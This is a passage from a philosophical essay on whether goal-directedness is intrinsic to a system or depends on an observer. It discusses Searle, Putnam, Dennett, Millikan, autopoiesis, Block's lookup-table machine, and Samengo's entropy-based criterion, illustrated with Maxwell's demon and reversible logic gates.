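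### The wall that runs a program

Dennett's opponents can also argue that a clever enough description will fit anything. Searle argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that, under the standard definition of a computer, an object runs a program if somebody can assign 0s and 1s to its physical states so that the states follow one another as the program requires. The wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the structure of Wordstar, an early word processor. Under this definition, the wall is running Wordstar, and a big enough wall is running every program.

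The philosopher Hilary Putnam similarly argued that every ordinary open physical system, such as a rock, implements every *finite-state automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, thinks this argument fails, but first reconstructs it. In his reconstruction, a rock implements an automaton if there is a mapping $f$ from the rock's physical states to the automaton's formal states such that, whenever physical state $p$ causes the rock to go into state $q$, the automaton goes from $f(p)$ to $f(q)$.

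Such a mapping is easy to make after the states have occurred. Suppose a heating controller goes through the states on, off, on, off in four minutes, while a rock warming in the sun goes through four slightly different physical states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. Somebody can map $r_1$ and $r_3$ to "on" and $r_2$ and $r_4$ to "off". Each state of the rock causes the next, and the labels follow the same order as the controller's states. If a system had a goal whenever its states matched those of a goal-directed machine, the rock would have the goal of keeping a room warm.

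*Computation Implementation Cognition* explains the two requirements that Chalmers adds. The state changes must be reliable and hold in circumstances that did not occur, and the physical system must match every change the automaton could make, not only those in one run. If somebody had opened a window in the second minute, the real controller would have left the heating on for longer. The rock's mapping does not cover that case, because it lists only the states the rock went through.

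These requirements are not quite enough. A rock could meet them if it contained a clock, which would take it through its states reliably under any conditions, and a part with enough spare states to assign to the runs that never happened. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong model and turns to automata whose states have an inner structure, which the physical system has to match part by part. An ordinary rock doesn't have the structure to match a complicated program in this way.

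Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of one program running on one input. However, a trace of one run provides little evidence about goals, as with the clockwork toy that gets past a wall only because the wall is open on the left.

*Caio Petroncini's Shortform* points out a simpler fault in Putnam's argument, which is that nobody can write down the rock's mapping without first knowing what the rock did. Engineers decide which voltages count as 1 before a computer runs anything. Dennett's description of the lectern has the same fault as Putnam's argument. The rock also fails his compression test, because a mapping for a run of a thousand steps needs a thousand separate entries and is no shorter than a list of the rock's states.

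Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection, which Preston separates from the argument about the wall, is that physics contains no symbols, so an observer has to assign them even when the mapping is good. This objection applies less clearly to goals, because whether a room stays warm doesn't depend on the symbols anyone assigns to it. Searle himself notes that people define thermostats and carburettors by their physical effects, which is why nobody claims that a carburettor can be made out of just anything.

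### Four choices behind one attribution

Abel and colleagues argue more systematically for dependence on the observer. They adopt four conditions for agency from earlier work and argue that checking each one requires a prior commitment. They call the set of four commitments a *reference frame*.

The observer first has to draw a boundary around the system, a choice that is also central to Samengo's account. Moving the boundary can change which rule for choosing actions is best. For example, in a program that learns by trial and error with a neural network, engineers can count either the whole network or only its last few layers as the agent. The best rule can differ between the two, even though the program is the same.

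The system must also be the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. To test this more exactly, researchers build a causal model, and the result depends on which variables they include. If a model of a house contains only the weather and the heating, the heating looks like a passive effect of the weather. If the model also contains the thermostat setting, an experimenter can ask whether changing the setting would change the heating.

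The third condition is that the system has a goal. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat whose output is always "20°", which an observer could describe as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. In the same spirit, a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. They support the point with a result about reward functions, which assign a number to each outcome so that a system pursues a goal by making the total as large as possible. If the rewards at successive steps are $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$, the total is

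$$V = r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots$$

If every reward is zero, then $V = 0$ whatever the system does, so every behaviour counts as perfect pursuit of the goal. To rule this out, researchers need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

Finally, the system has to adapt what it does to its situation. A thermostat adapts if switching the heating on when the room cools is enough, but not if adapting means changing the rule it follows, because that rule is fixed. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which requires all four conditions, also depends on the frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a precise definition of frames and a proof to later work.

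### From "depends on a choice" to "arbitrary"

Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Velocity depends on the frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second moves at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Neither figure is more correct than the other, but anyone who measures 5 relative to the train has made a mistake. A goal attribution, like the patterns of Ashby's semaphore, could also be relative to a frame and still be true or false within it.

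The comparison also exposes a gap in the argument. Physicists have strong evidence that the laws of nature take the same form in every frame that moves at a constant velocity, so the laws give no reason to prefer the ground to the train. Nobody has shown anything similar for goals. Abel and colleagues argue that many systems have at least two plausible frames that give different answers, but one of these frames could still be better. All the plausible frames might also agree about a dog and disagree only about thermostats. Even when the choice of frame varies, there can be a reason for it, as in Bohr's example of the stick, where the person's activity helps determine where to draw the boundary.

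Abel and colleagues, following Dennett, suggest choosing between frames by their predictive success. This rules out their strangest examples. The zero reward function fits everything a system could do, so it predicts nothing in particular. Attributing a goal to the broken thermostat predicts its output, but so does describing it as stuck. If somebody turns the dial to 23° and the output stays at 20°, there is no reason to mention a goal.

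However, Dennett accepts that predictions from physics are more accurate than predictions from design, which are more accurate than predictions from goals. If only accuracy counted, the best frame would contain only particles, and the dog would have no goal. The intentional stance is the best choice only if the effort of making a prediction also counts, and this effort depends on who is predicting and why.

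Dennett illustrates the trade-off with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern, makes 100 bets a day and wins 75. Brown uses a more complicated pattern, so he has time for only 40 bets, but he wins 38. If each win earns £1 and each mistake costs £1, Jones makes £50 a day and Brown makes £36. If each mistake costs £10, Jones loses £175 a day while Brown still makes £18. Both patterns are real, and which is better to use depends on how much a mistake costs.

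The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that rival interpretations of a person were no more troubling than the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the disagreement can be more serious, because two people, Jones and Brown, might attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella and make different predictions about what she will do. If each predicts correctly some of the time and neither can find a way to improve, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one set of beliefs and desires hers. He still thinks people can reject an interpretation as wrong if it needs too many far-fetched excuses.

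Past success may also be a poor guide to new circumstances. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that even if an AI system's behaviour has fitted a goal in every situation observed so far, this alone gives no reason to expect it to fit in a very different one. jbkjr replies that people can demand a description that also works in new situations, but agrees that finding one requires assumptions about the system's internal workings. Predictive success can therefore rule out many frames, but it can identify a single one only after somebody has decided what to predict, in which circumstances, and with how much effort.

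### Who attributes goals to the observer?

If goals depend on an observer, the observer's own goals need explaining. People attribute goals to predict, explain or repair things, so attributing a goal seems to be itself goal-directed. If a system has a goal only when somebody attributes one to it, then a dog's goal requires an observer who has the goal of understanding the dog, that observer's goal requires a second observer, and so on without end.

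The regress defeats the claim that a goal exists only when somebody attributes it, but not Dennett's view, which requires only that the intentional stance *would* work if anyone adopted it. Similarly, the Moon had a velocity relative to the Earth long before there was anybody to measure it. Dennett adds that observers cannot avoid taking the stance towards themselves. His Martians might never think of people as having beliefs and desires, but if they predict things and communicate with one another, they must think of themselves that way.

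jbkjr gives an account of how this might happen in a human mind. One part of the mind applies the intentional stance to other parts, or to the mind as a whole, and people experience the result as having goals of their own. This explains how a person can be both the observer and the observed. It does not stop the regress for anybody who thinks that goals need an actual attributor, since the part that does the attributing would then need another part to attribute a goal to it.

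Another way to end the chain of observers is to deny that attributing a goal always serves a goal. Clarke, in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, argues that people identify some simple goals by a fast process more like hearing speech sounds than like reasoning. He cites an experiment in which three-month-old infants adjusted their posture within about a tenth of a second of an adult starting to reach down to pick them up. Clarke warns against relying too much on one experiment, and the infants may have responded to the movement itself instead of its goal. But if Clarke is right, an infant can identify a goal without trying to predict or explain anything, and the chain can stop there, though someone might still ask what purpose this process in the infant serves.

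A milder form of the regress also arises for those who choose a frame by its predictive success. The best frame depends on which errors matter to the observer, and that depends on what the observer is trying to do. Two people could describe each other's goals in this way without contradiction, just as two passing trains each have a velocity relative to the other. But neither description would explain how errors came to matter to anyone. Searle answers that the observer's own desires are intrinsic and exist without anyone attributing them. Anyone who accepts this answer accepts that some goals do not depend on an observer, and then has to say which other systems have such goals.

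## Philosophical arguments that goals belong to the system

Searle's answer doesn't explain what gives a system a goal of its own. A system's input-output mapping isn't enough if two systems can have the same mapping while only one has the goal. Philosophers have looked for the rest of the explanation in how the system came to behave as it does, what its behaviour does for the system, and how it turns inputs into outputs.

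### Goals from past selection

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a system does something for the sake of an outcome when the behaviour tends to bring about the outcome and occurs *because* it has that tendency. Rolling takes a stone to the valley, but that doesn't help explain why stones roll. Dogs, by contrast, presumably bury bones partly because ancestors that hid food from their rivals ate better and left more offspring.

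The second condition seems to admit even rivers. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a river that carves its own bed, which then channels more of the water. The river follows its course because doing so in the past deepened the bed, so by Wright's definition it seems to flow there in order to deepen the bed. Ruth Millikan, who published the best-known version of the history view in 1984, avoids this result by defining a thing's *proper function* as whatever its predecessors did that helps explain why copies of them exist. Pumping blood is a proper function of hearts because animals whose hearts pumped blood passed on genes for more hearts. Deepening the bed is not a proper function of a river, because the river is not a copy of an earlier one.

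Defining goals by a system's history allows for failure, which behavioural definitions struggled to do. In Millikan's example, the function of sperm cells is to fertilise an egg, although almost all of them fail. The same reasoning answers Bedau's point about the faulty thermostat that holds a room at 30°C. Manufacturers kept producing thermostats of that design because earlier ones held rooms at the temperature on the dial, so the faulty one has failed to meet its goal rather than acquired a new one.

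The view has an awkward consequence, which philosophers usually discuss with an example that Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, goes home and appears to write philosophy. He would respond to anything just as Davidson would have done, so the two share every input-output mapping and every internal mechanism. But Swampman has no ancestors, and his heart and brain are not copies of anything that selection favoured. On Millikan's view he therefore has no goals when he first reaches for a glass of water, and she accepts that conclusion. (Davidson himself was making a slightly different point, that a creature's thoughts depend on its own past dealings with the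 world.)

Some versions of the history view soften this by counting other kinds of selection, such as learning. If Swampman tries two doors and keeps using the one that opens, he now uses it because it opens, so he has acquired a goal. Yet it seems odd that his second walk to that door had a goal when his first, which looked the same, did not. Defenders can answer that biology often classifies things by ancestry, so that an animal on another planet that happened to look exactly like a dog would not be a dog.

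People who hold that goals are observer-relative can reply that history doesn't determine a single description of the goal. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In the ponds where its ancestors lived, most of these were flies, and flies were food, so selection could have been for catching specks, flies or food. Millikan can exclude specks. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that she requires the match between a signal and what it stands for to help make the signal useful, and specks that weren't food never nourished a frog. "Flies" and "food" are harder to separate, because every fly the ancestors ate was also food. Dennett gives the example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters. If somebody moves it to Panama, it accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size, and its new owners may keep it for that reason. Nothing inside the machine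 determines which coin it is for, and Dennett thinks evolution leaves a similar uncertainty about frogs.

An observer also has to decide whose history of selection counts. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but the sting may protect the colony. Biologists can investigate whether selection acted on bees, on colonies or on both. If it acted on both, the observer's choice of boundary determines whether the goal belongs to the bee or to the colony.

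### Goals from self-maintenance

Swampman breathes, digests and heals from the moment he appears. This is enough to give him goals if a system's goals come from what its activity does for it now.

This view grew out of a theory that denied goals to living things altogether. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living thing as an *autopoietic*, or self-producing, system. Such a system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. Maturana and Varela thought they could explain life this way without mentioning purposes, which they assigned to the observer's description. *Living systems* calls this attitude strict naturalism, the idea that natural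 phenomena happen as they do without having goals.

Varela later changed his mind. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) argues against treating organisms only *as if* they had purposes, a tradition it traces to a narrow reading of Immanuel Kant. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, Weber and Varela start with metabolism. An organism, unlike a stone, has to keep replacing its matter to continue existing, and its surroundings can help or hinder this. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. Weber and Varela conclude that every organism has the goal of maintaining itself, and that other things acquire value for it because of that goal.

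Most of this describes what organisms do and what happens if they stop. Concluding that they are *trying* to continue takes a further premise. A candle flame also lasts only while it melts more wax and draws in more air, but few people would say it is trying to stay alight. Weber and Varela base the premise on experience. They argue that people know from their own case what it is to want to go on living, and can recognise the same thing in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. A sceptic would call this projection, and could say the same of someone who saw a wish to continue in the flame. Weber and Varela themselves say that the purposes of organisms are objective "not in an absolute sense", but only insofar as an organism is a centre that organises matter into a living body and a world around it.

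Self-production alone also gives an organism no reason to prefer a good situation to a bad one, since a cell either continues to produce itself or doesn't. A bacterium with plenty of sugar and one whose sugar will soon run out are both producing themselves. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore adds *adaptivity*, the ability to detect that the limits of survival are approaching and act in time. On his account, an action begins when the organism senses a harmful trend, continues while the organism works against it, and ends when the organism has reversed it. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) accept that additions of this kind extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it.

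In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turn these ideas into three conditions. An agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*), be the source of its own activity (*interactional asymmetry*) and regulate that activity by its own norms (*normativity*). Their formal definition also requires the regulation to be adaptive, which Abel and colleagues treat as a fourth condition. A gas in a container lacks individuality, because only the container holds it together. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten gets what it needs but isn't the source of the interaction. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body but doesn't follow any of the person's norms. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the conditions.

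Interactional asymmetry is the hardest to define. If it depended on who supplied the energy, a gliding bird would not be acting, which was also the trouble with the definition that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave. Statistical measures of influence don't solve the problem either, since a diver and somebody who has fallen off a cliff move in much the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for a change that the system makes to the conditions of its own interaction with the environment. If $S$ is the state of the system and $E$ the state of the environment,

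$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \subset Q .$$

In the first two equations, the system and the environment affect each other under a set of conditions $Q$. In the third, the system changes some of those conditions, $p$, during a period $T$. The diver pushes off from the edge, replacing the conditions of standing on rock with those of free fall. Gravity causes nearly all the motion after that, but the diver changed the conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge a potential problem in deciding what counts as such a change.

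They use individuality to avoid an infinite regress of observers. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. If an agent's boundary were like this, an observer would have to draw it, another observer would have to draw the first observer's boundary, and so on. They therefore define the boundary by how processes depend on each other. Each process in the system depends on at least one other process in the network, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. Sunlight is not part of a plant, because the plant depends on the sun but the sun doesn't depend on the plant. A thermostat has no individuality in this sense, because switching the heating on doesn't help rebuild its sensor or its switch.

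This replaces a free choice with a test, but somebody still has to choose which processes to test. A beaver repairs its dam, which would otherwise decay, and the pond behind the dam protects the beaver. By the rule, the dam seems to be part of the system, but a biologist who tested only the processes inside the beaver's skin would miss it. Barandiaran and colleagues also count networks of habits or social practices as systems, and these can overlap in the same matter. Lighting a cigarette, for example, strengthens a smoking habit but damages the smoker's lungs, so whether it succeeds or fails depends on whether the observer takes the habit or the body as the system. Barandiaran and Rama would answer that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, and that only a whole web of habits has an identity to maintain. That excludes the smoking habit, but somebody still has to decide how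 large and how tightly connected a web must be.

*Living systems* makes a more basic objection: even if everyone agrees on the boundary, the dynamics of organisms and their environments don't justify the goal-related concepts that Di Paolo and others draw from them. An observer could use the equations above to predict everything a bacterium does without mentioning a norm. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds an ambiguity in how this school defines value and norms, and asks whether it has shown that organisms really have purposes or has only explained why they seem to.

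### From survival to a buried bone

Even if every organism aims to stay alive, this doesn't explain what a dog is trying to do with a bone. To account for such particular goals, Barandiaran and Rama start with the idea that a goal is an attractor, a state that a system moves towards from a range of starting points. On its own, this definition makes mistakes impossible, because any state the system ends up in counts as its goal. It would also make death the main goal of every living thing. Nor does it distinguish a marble that stays at the bottom of its bowl from a dog that buries its bone and then does something else. Barandiaran and Rama therefore treat a goal as a temporary attractor that gives way to others once the system has reached it.

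Goals are also nested, so that some serve as means to others. In one example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. Neither the refrigerator nor the pantry has any ginger ale, so the guest tries a shop and then a café, and afterwards still has to find the glass. If the guest had been unable to get the drink, they would have had to switch to a different goal, such as finding something else that felt festive.

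For behaviour to be directed at a goal, the goal has to shape it from the start. If somebody happens to find a €50 note in the street, their walk wasn't directed at the note, but bending down to pick it up is. Barandiaran and Rama, like Nagel, also require persistence and plasticity along the way. After a success the system should move on, and after a failure it should adjust, try another way or give up and do something else. A broken washing machine that repeats the same programme forever does none of these things.

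Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants aged about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. Then the experimenter hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant often searches at A again. An observer who judged only by where the infant ends up would conclude that its goal was to reach A. But infants look at the people around them more often just after an unsuccessful search, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. Barandiaran and Rama explain the mistake as a conflict between looking towards B and moving towards A out of habit. There is little evidence about what infants do after the mistake, because experimenters usually start a new trial. Barandiaran and Rama report that some infants go straight from A to B, but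 they know this only from conversations with experimenters.

An observer still has choices to make. Barandiaran and Rama mention that the infant may also want to please the adult. They also accept that the same manoeuvre can look like a change of method within one attempt or a new attempt after a failure, depending on how closely the observer examines it.

Hill and colleagues treat the possibility of mistakes as central to all goal-directedness, even in parts of the body that nobody would say have desires. Blood should clot at a wound, but platelets, the blood cells that start the clot, cannot detect wounds. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that is exposed when a blood vessel is injured. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker*. The same sequence can occur on a fatty plaque in an uninjured artery, and the resulting clot can block the artery.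 The mapping from marker to response is the same in both cases, but it leaves out what produced the marker, which is what makes one clot correct and the other a mistake.

A response to a marker can also change. The worm *C. elegans* is at first drawn to the smell of some harmful bacteria and later learns to avoid it. The bacteria and their smell stay the same, so McShea's fields don't explain this change, just as they didn't explain the difference between the beetle and the pebble.

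Markers help answer an objection that Matthen and Levy raised against Nagel in 1984. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells by the same means it uses against infections, so Nagel's account seems to imply that destroying the body is its goal. Hill and colleagues answer that the immune system's goal is still to destroy infections, but that it has responded to a marker on body cells that it can't distinguish from a marker of infection.

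However, their definition of a marker already mentions a goal, because a marker has to indicate something the system's behaviour is directed towards. Somebody who didn't know that clotting prevents blood loss would have no grounds for calling the clot on the plaque a mistake. Hill and colleagues rely on general agreement that organisms have some survival goals, and set aside the question of whether goal-directed behaviour requires a system to *have* a goal. A defender of observer-relative goals could accept their whole account and add that biologists chose survival as the standard.

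### Goals in the mechanism

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that has the same mapping as a thinker but works differently inside. Programmers write out every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Whenever somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It converses as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its responses, not just on what they are.

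Block was writing about intelligence, but somebody could make the same argument about goals. Suppose a heating controller receives one of ten temperature readings every minute for an hour. A table with the right output for every possible sequence of readings would need

$$10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^{60} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{60}$$

entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. For that hour, it would control the heating exactly as a thermostat does. But to make the room two degrees warmer, somebody would have to rewrite a large part of the table, whereas the thermostat needs only one turn of its dial. On the internal-mechanism view, having a goal depends partly on having something inside, like the dial's setting, that guides many different responses.

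One reply is that the table is too large for anyone to build, so any real system that responds so well to so many situations must use a shorter method, and its behaviour is good evidence that it does. The table's outputs also contain a real pattern by Dennett's compression test, since "it keeps the room at 20°C" is far shorter than the table. An observer still has to decide whether the system is only the table or also includes the programmers who wrote its entries. Nothing in the table works towards a warm room, but the programmers wanted the room to be warm and worked out how to make it so.

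Hill and colleagues object to definitions like Mayr's, which requires a genetic program, because such a program directs song in some bird species, while birds of other species learn it. Scientists are also still investigating whether birds need memory and learning to build a nest or only a few simple rules, and a definition that required one of these mechanisms would prejudge the answer. Barandiaran and Rama also deny that a goal has to be explicitly encoded anywhere, since it may be a pattern in how many activities constrain one another. If so, someone looking for a stored target might find none in a system that has a goal.

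### What argument can settle

An ordinary dog has the ancestry, self-maintenance and mechanism that different accounts require for goals, so nobody has to choose between the accounts to conclude that it has them. The choice matters for Swampman, who maintains himself but has no ancestors, and for Block's machine, which responds sensibly without thinking. Such examples show that somebody who accepts one of these accounts cannot infer a goal from a mapping alone, even a complete one.

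The examples don't show which account is right. Nobody can examine Swampman, and each verdict about him follows from a definition. Someone who finds Millikan's verdict absurd has a reason to reject her definition, but can also reasonably keep the definition and give up the intuition.

Once an observer has chosen a system, there are facts about which of its processes sustain one another, which of its ancestors reproduced and whether a single setting guides many of its responses. But someone can accept all these facts and still deny that they amount to having a goal, without being wrong about how the system works. *Living systems*, for example, denies that self-maintenance amounts to having a goal.

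## Many-to-one mappings, entropy and the choice of boundary

In an essay that appeared as a preprint in 2017 and as a book chapter in 2018, Samengo argues that an observer can attribute a goal to a system if and only if the system's entropy falls. The observer only has to compare how uncertain the system's state is at the start and at the end. The criterion doesn't depend on the system's ancestry, self-maintenance or mechanism. She also argues that whether entropy falls depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary.

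### From many beginnings to one end

Samengo's argument starts from the idea that a goal-directed system follows a many-to-one mapping from its initial states to its goal, which lowers its entropy. Samengo allows for more than one end state, as long as the range of end states is much narrower than the range of starting states. A dog may have several hiding places in mind, and the footballer Lionel Messi can put the ball anywhere in a goal 24 feet wide and 8 feet high. DNA replication also leaves some freedom, because swapping two identical nucleotides makes no difference to the new strand.

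Samengo's other main premise is that the basic laws of physics are reversible, which makes the mapping from earlier to later states of the world one-to-one. Entropy therefore never falls in a description that leaves nothing out, so by her criterion such a description contains no goals.

Entropy therefore falls only in descriptions that omit some variables, and those variables hold the missing information about the starting state. They may be microscopic, like the motions of molecules in warm air, or they may describe something that has left the system by the time it reaches its goal.

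### Eight shelves and one door

Suppose a warehouse robot has to take a parcel to the door from one of eight shelves, each equally likely. When it does, the entropy of the parcel's position falls from 3 bits to 0, and somebody who finds the parcel at the door cannot tell which shelf it came from. Now suppose the robot records the shelf number in a blank memory before it moves the parcel. The final entropy then depends on whether the observer includes the memory in the system.

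| System | At the start | After the robot records the shelf | After it moves the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel's position | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Robot's memory | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Both together | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

After the recording, the parcel and memory together have an entropy of 3 bits instead of 6, because the memory always matches the shelf. At the end, the parcel is always at the door, but the memory holds a different number for each starting shelf. The same delivery is therefore a one-to-one mapping from start to end for the parcel and memory together, but a many-to-one mapping for the parcel's position alone.

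Samengo writes that observers bring goals into existence, but also that they share the credit with the world. The table supports the second remark better than the first. Of the three possible boundaries, only the one around the memory alone contains a fall in entropy, and an observer who chooses that boundary does not cause the fall.

Before the robot fetches the second parcel, its memory may hold any of eight old shelf numbers and the new parcel may be on any of eight shelves, which makes 64 possible starting states. If the memory has room for only one number, there are only eight acceptable end states, each with the new parcel at the door and its shelf number in the memory. No one-to-one mapping can take 64 states to eight, so information about the old number has to leave the robot.

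Samengo concludes that any system that pursues a goal repeatedly needs something like a metabolism, even if it isn't alive. It has to take in ordered things and get rid of disordered ones. For example, the enzymes that help copy DNA change shape as they add each nucleotide, and they cannot continue until something restores them. Animal cells take in glucose, whose atoms are arranged in large, ordered molecules, and release carbon dioxide, water and heat, which can be arranged in many more ways.

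### Maxwell's demon

In the nineteenth century, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a process much like the robot's. A gas fills two chambers connected by a small hole, and a demon controls a sliding door over the hole. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so eventually they are all on the left. If there are 100 molecules and each was equally likely to begin on either side, the entropy of their left-or-right positions falls from 100 bits to 0.

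This seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that the entropy of a closed system doesn't fall. In the explanation that Samengo adopts, the demon has to record where each molecule is before deciding whether to open the door. The demon's memory gains the information that the gas loses about its initial state. If the boundary includes the demon, entropy stays constant.

The physicist Charles Bennett showed that the demon can store this information without using energy as long as its memory begins blank. Erasing the memory is different. Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, argued that computers inevitably contain devices whose inputs cannot be worked out from their outputs, and that each such operation generates a minimum amount of heat. The usual figure for erasing one bit is

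$$E = kT \ln 2 ,$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. (Samengo leaves out the factor $\ln 2$, which is about 0.69.) At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Two grams of hydrogen contain about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, so a demon that erased one bit for each would need about 1,700 joules. A piston that slowly squeezed the same gas into half the space at constant temperature would need the same amount, so the demon saves nothing.

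Some writers dispute this explanation. A critical essay in *Inference* (2019) describes Landauer's link between logic and heat as a speculation, and *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the entropy increase to the earlier step of measurement. Samengo's point about boundaries holds even if these objections are correct. If the gas and the demon together follow a one-to-one mapping, the uncertainty that the gas loses must appear in the demon or in the relation between the two.

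### Logic that loses nothing

Ordinary computer logic also merges states. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the inputs have an entropy of 2 bits. The output is 0 three times out of four, so its entropy is only 0.811 bits. LibreTexts' *Reversible computers* calculates that losing the other 1.189 bits takes at least $3.4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

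In *Conservative Logic*, Fredkin and Toffoli (1982) developed a model of computation whose operations are reversible, like the laws of physics. The usual modern version of their best-known gate has three inputs. If the first is 1, the gate swaps the other two, and if the first is 0, it leaves them alone. To compute A AND B, somebody feeds in A, B and a constant 0.

| Inputs (A, B, constant) | Outputs | A AND B (the last output) |
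|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

Each row has a different set of outputs, so a reader can work out A and B from all three outputs, but the last one alone isn't enough. Engineers call the other two outputs *garbage* because they aren't part of the answer, but they preserve information about the inputs, much as the robot's memory preserves information about its past. The gate's mapping from inputs to outputs is one-to-one if the garbage is counted and many-to-one if it isn't.

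### What one trip shows

An observer has to know a system's mapping before working out whether its entropy falls, and one observation does little to settle the question. In Samengo's example, a single trip cannot show that a car drives itself. Suppose the car can start from any of eight places and finish at any of the same eight. There are $8^8 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible start-to-end mappings, of which $8! = 40{,}320$, or 0.24%, are one-to-one. If an observer sees the car drive from the station to the football ground, $8^7 = 2{,}097{,}152$ mappings remain, of which $7! = 5{,}040$, again 0.24%, are one-to-one. The trip rules out seven-eighths of the mappings but doesn't change the proportion that are many-to-one and so merge states.

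If the car also reaches the football ground from the library, a one-to-one mapping no longer fits. But this doesn't show that the car would get there from the other six places, or through heavier traffic.

### Does falling entropy imply a goal?

Samengo claims that an observer can attribute a goal to any system whose entropy falls. For example, if the observer leaves out the demon, its gas "wants" to shrink into the left chamber, which she considers a rather accurate description of what the gas does. The marble in a bowl also qualifies, since friction turns the information about where it started into heat. So does water in an ice tray, because its molecules settle into a crystal while the freezer carries their heat away.

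Samengo's criterion is deliberately broad. In an online discussion of the essay, William Ekeson suggested that real agency requires a system to regulate its inner and outer conditions for its own survival. Samengo answered that she had no clear notion of what it takes to be alive, since even ideas replicate and disappear. She therefore preferred to require only a reduction in entropy.

But the claim is then close to true by definition. Samengo defines the goal as the restricted range of states that the system ends up in, so any system whose entropy falls counts as having a goal. Barandiaran and Rama's objection to treating every attractor as a goal applies here too, because a system can never make a mistake if its goal is wherever it ends up.

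Samengo thinks that observers should use this freedom selectively. They attribute purposes only when a system has no evident source of order, or when that source would take too much effort to represent. For example, nobody says that the air in a bicycle pump wants to shrink, because they can see the hand on the pump. Attributing goals may also lead to bad predictions. Somebody who sees a hidden intention behind everything will predict very little. Even a single goal can mislead if, for example, the demon works only on weekdays. An observer who believes that the gas wants to shrink will then be wrong every weekend, and needs a model that includes the days of the week.

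These are sensible reasons to decline, but they depend on what the observer knows and how much effort a prediction is worth, as they did for Dennett. Falling entropy therefore makes it possible to attribute a goal in Samengo's sense, but doesn't justify doing so. Her rule also means that an observer who discovers the demon should stop attributing a goal to the gas, even though the gas hasn't changed.

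An exchange with Natesh Ganesh, an engineer who had entered the same essay contest, shows a gap in the criterion. He imagined a system whose four distinguishable states evolve one-to-one, so its entropy stays the same. An observer assigns one logical value to one of the end states and the other value to the remaining three, then says the system has achieved the goal of being an AND gate. Samengo replied that the observer's labelling merges states, so entropy does fall, though perhaps only in the observer's head.

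If merging states in the label is enough to lower entropy, then entropy can fall for any system. An observer could record a stone's position to the nearest centimetre in the morning and write only "on Earth" in the evening. The entropy of the description would fall from many bits to 0 even if the stone never moved. To rule this out, the observer has to describe the start and the end with the same variable and the same precision. Samengo's examples mostly do this. For example, the position of a ball means the same thing at kick-off and when somebody scores.

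### Does a goal imply falling entropy?

A photocopier is a problem for the converse claim, that a goal always involves a fall in entropy. It succeeds only if different originals produce different copies. If there are eight equally likely originals, the mapping from original to copy is one-to-one, and the entropy is 3 bits for both the originals and the copies. A human translator is a clearer example, because translators certainly have goals, and a good one tries not to merge sentences that differ in meaning.

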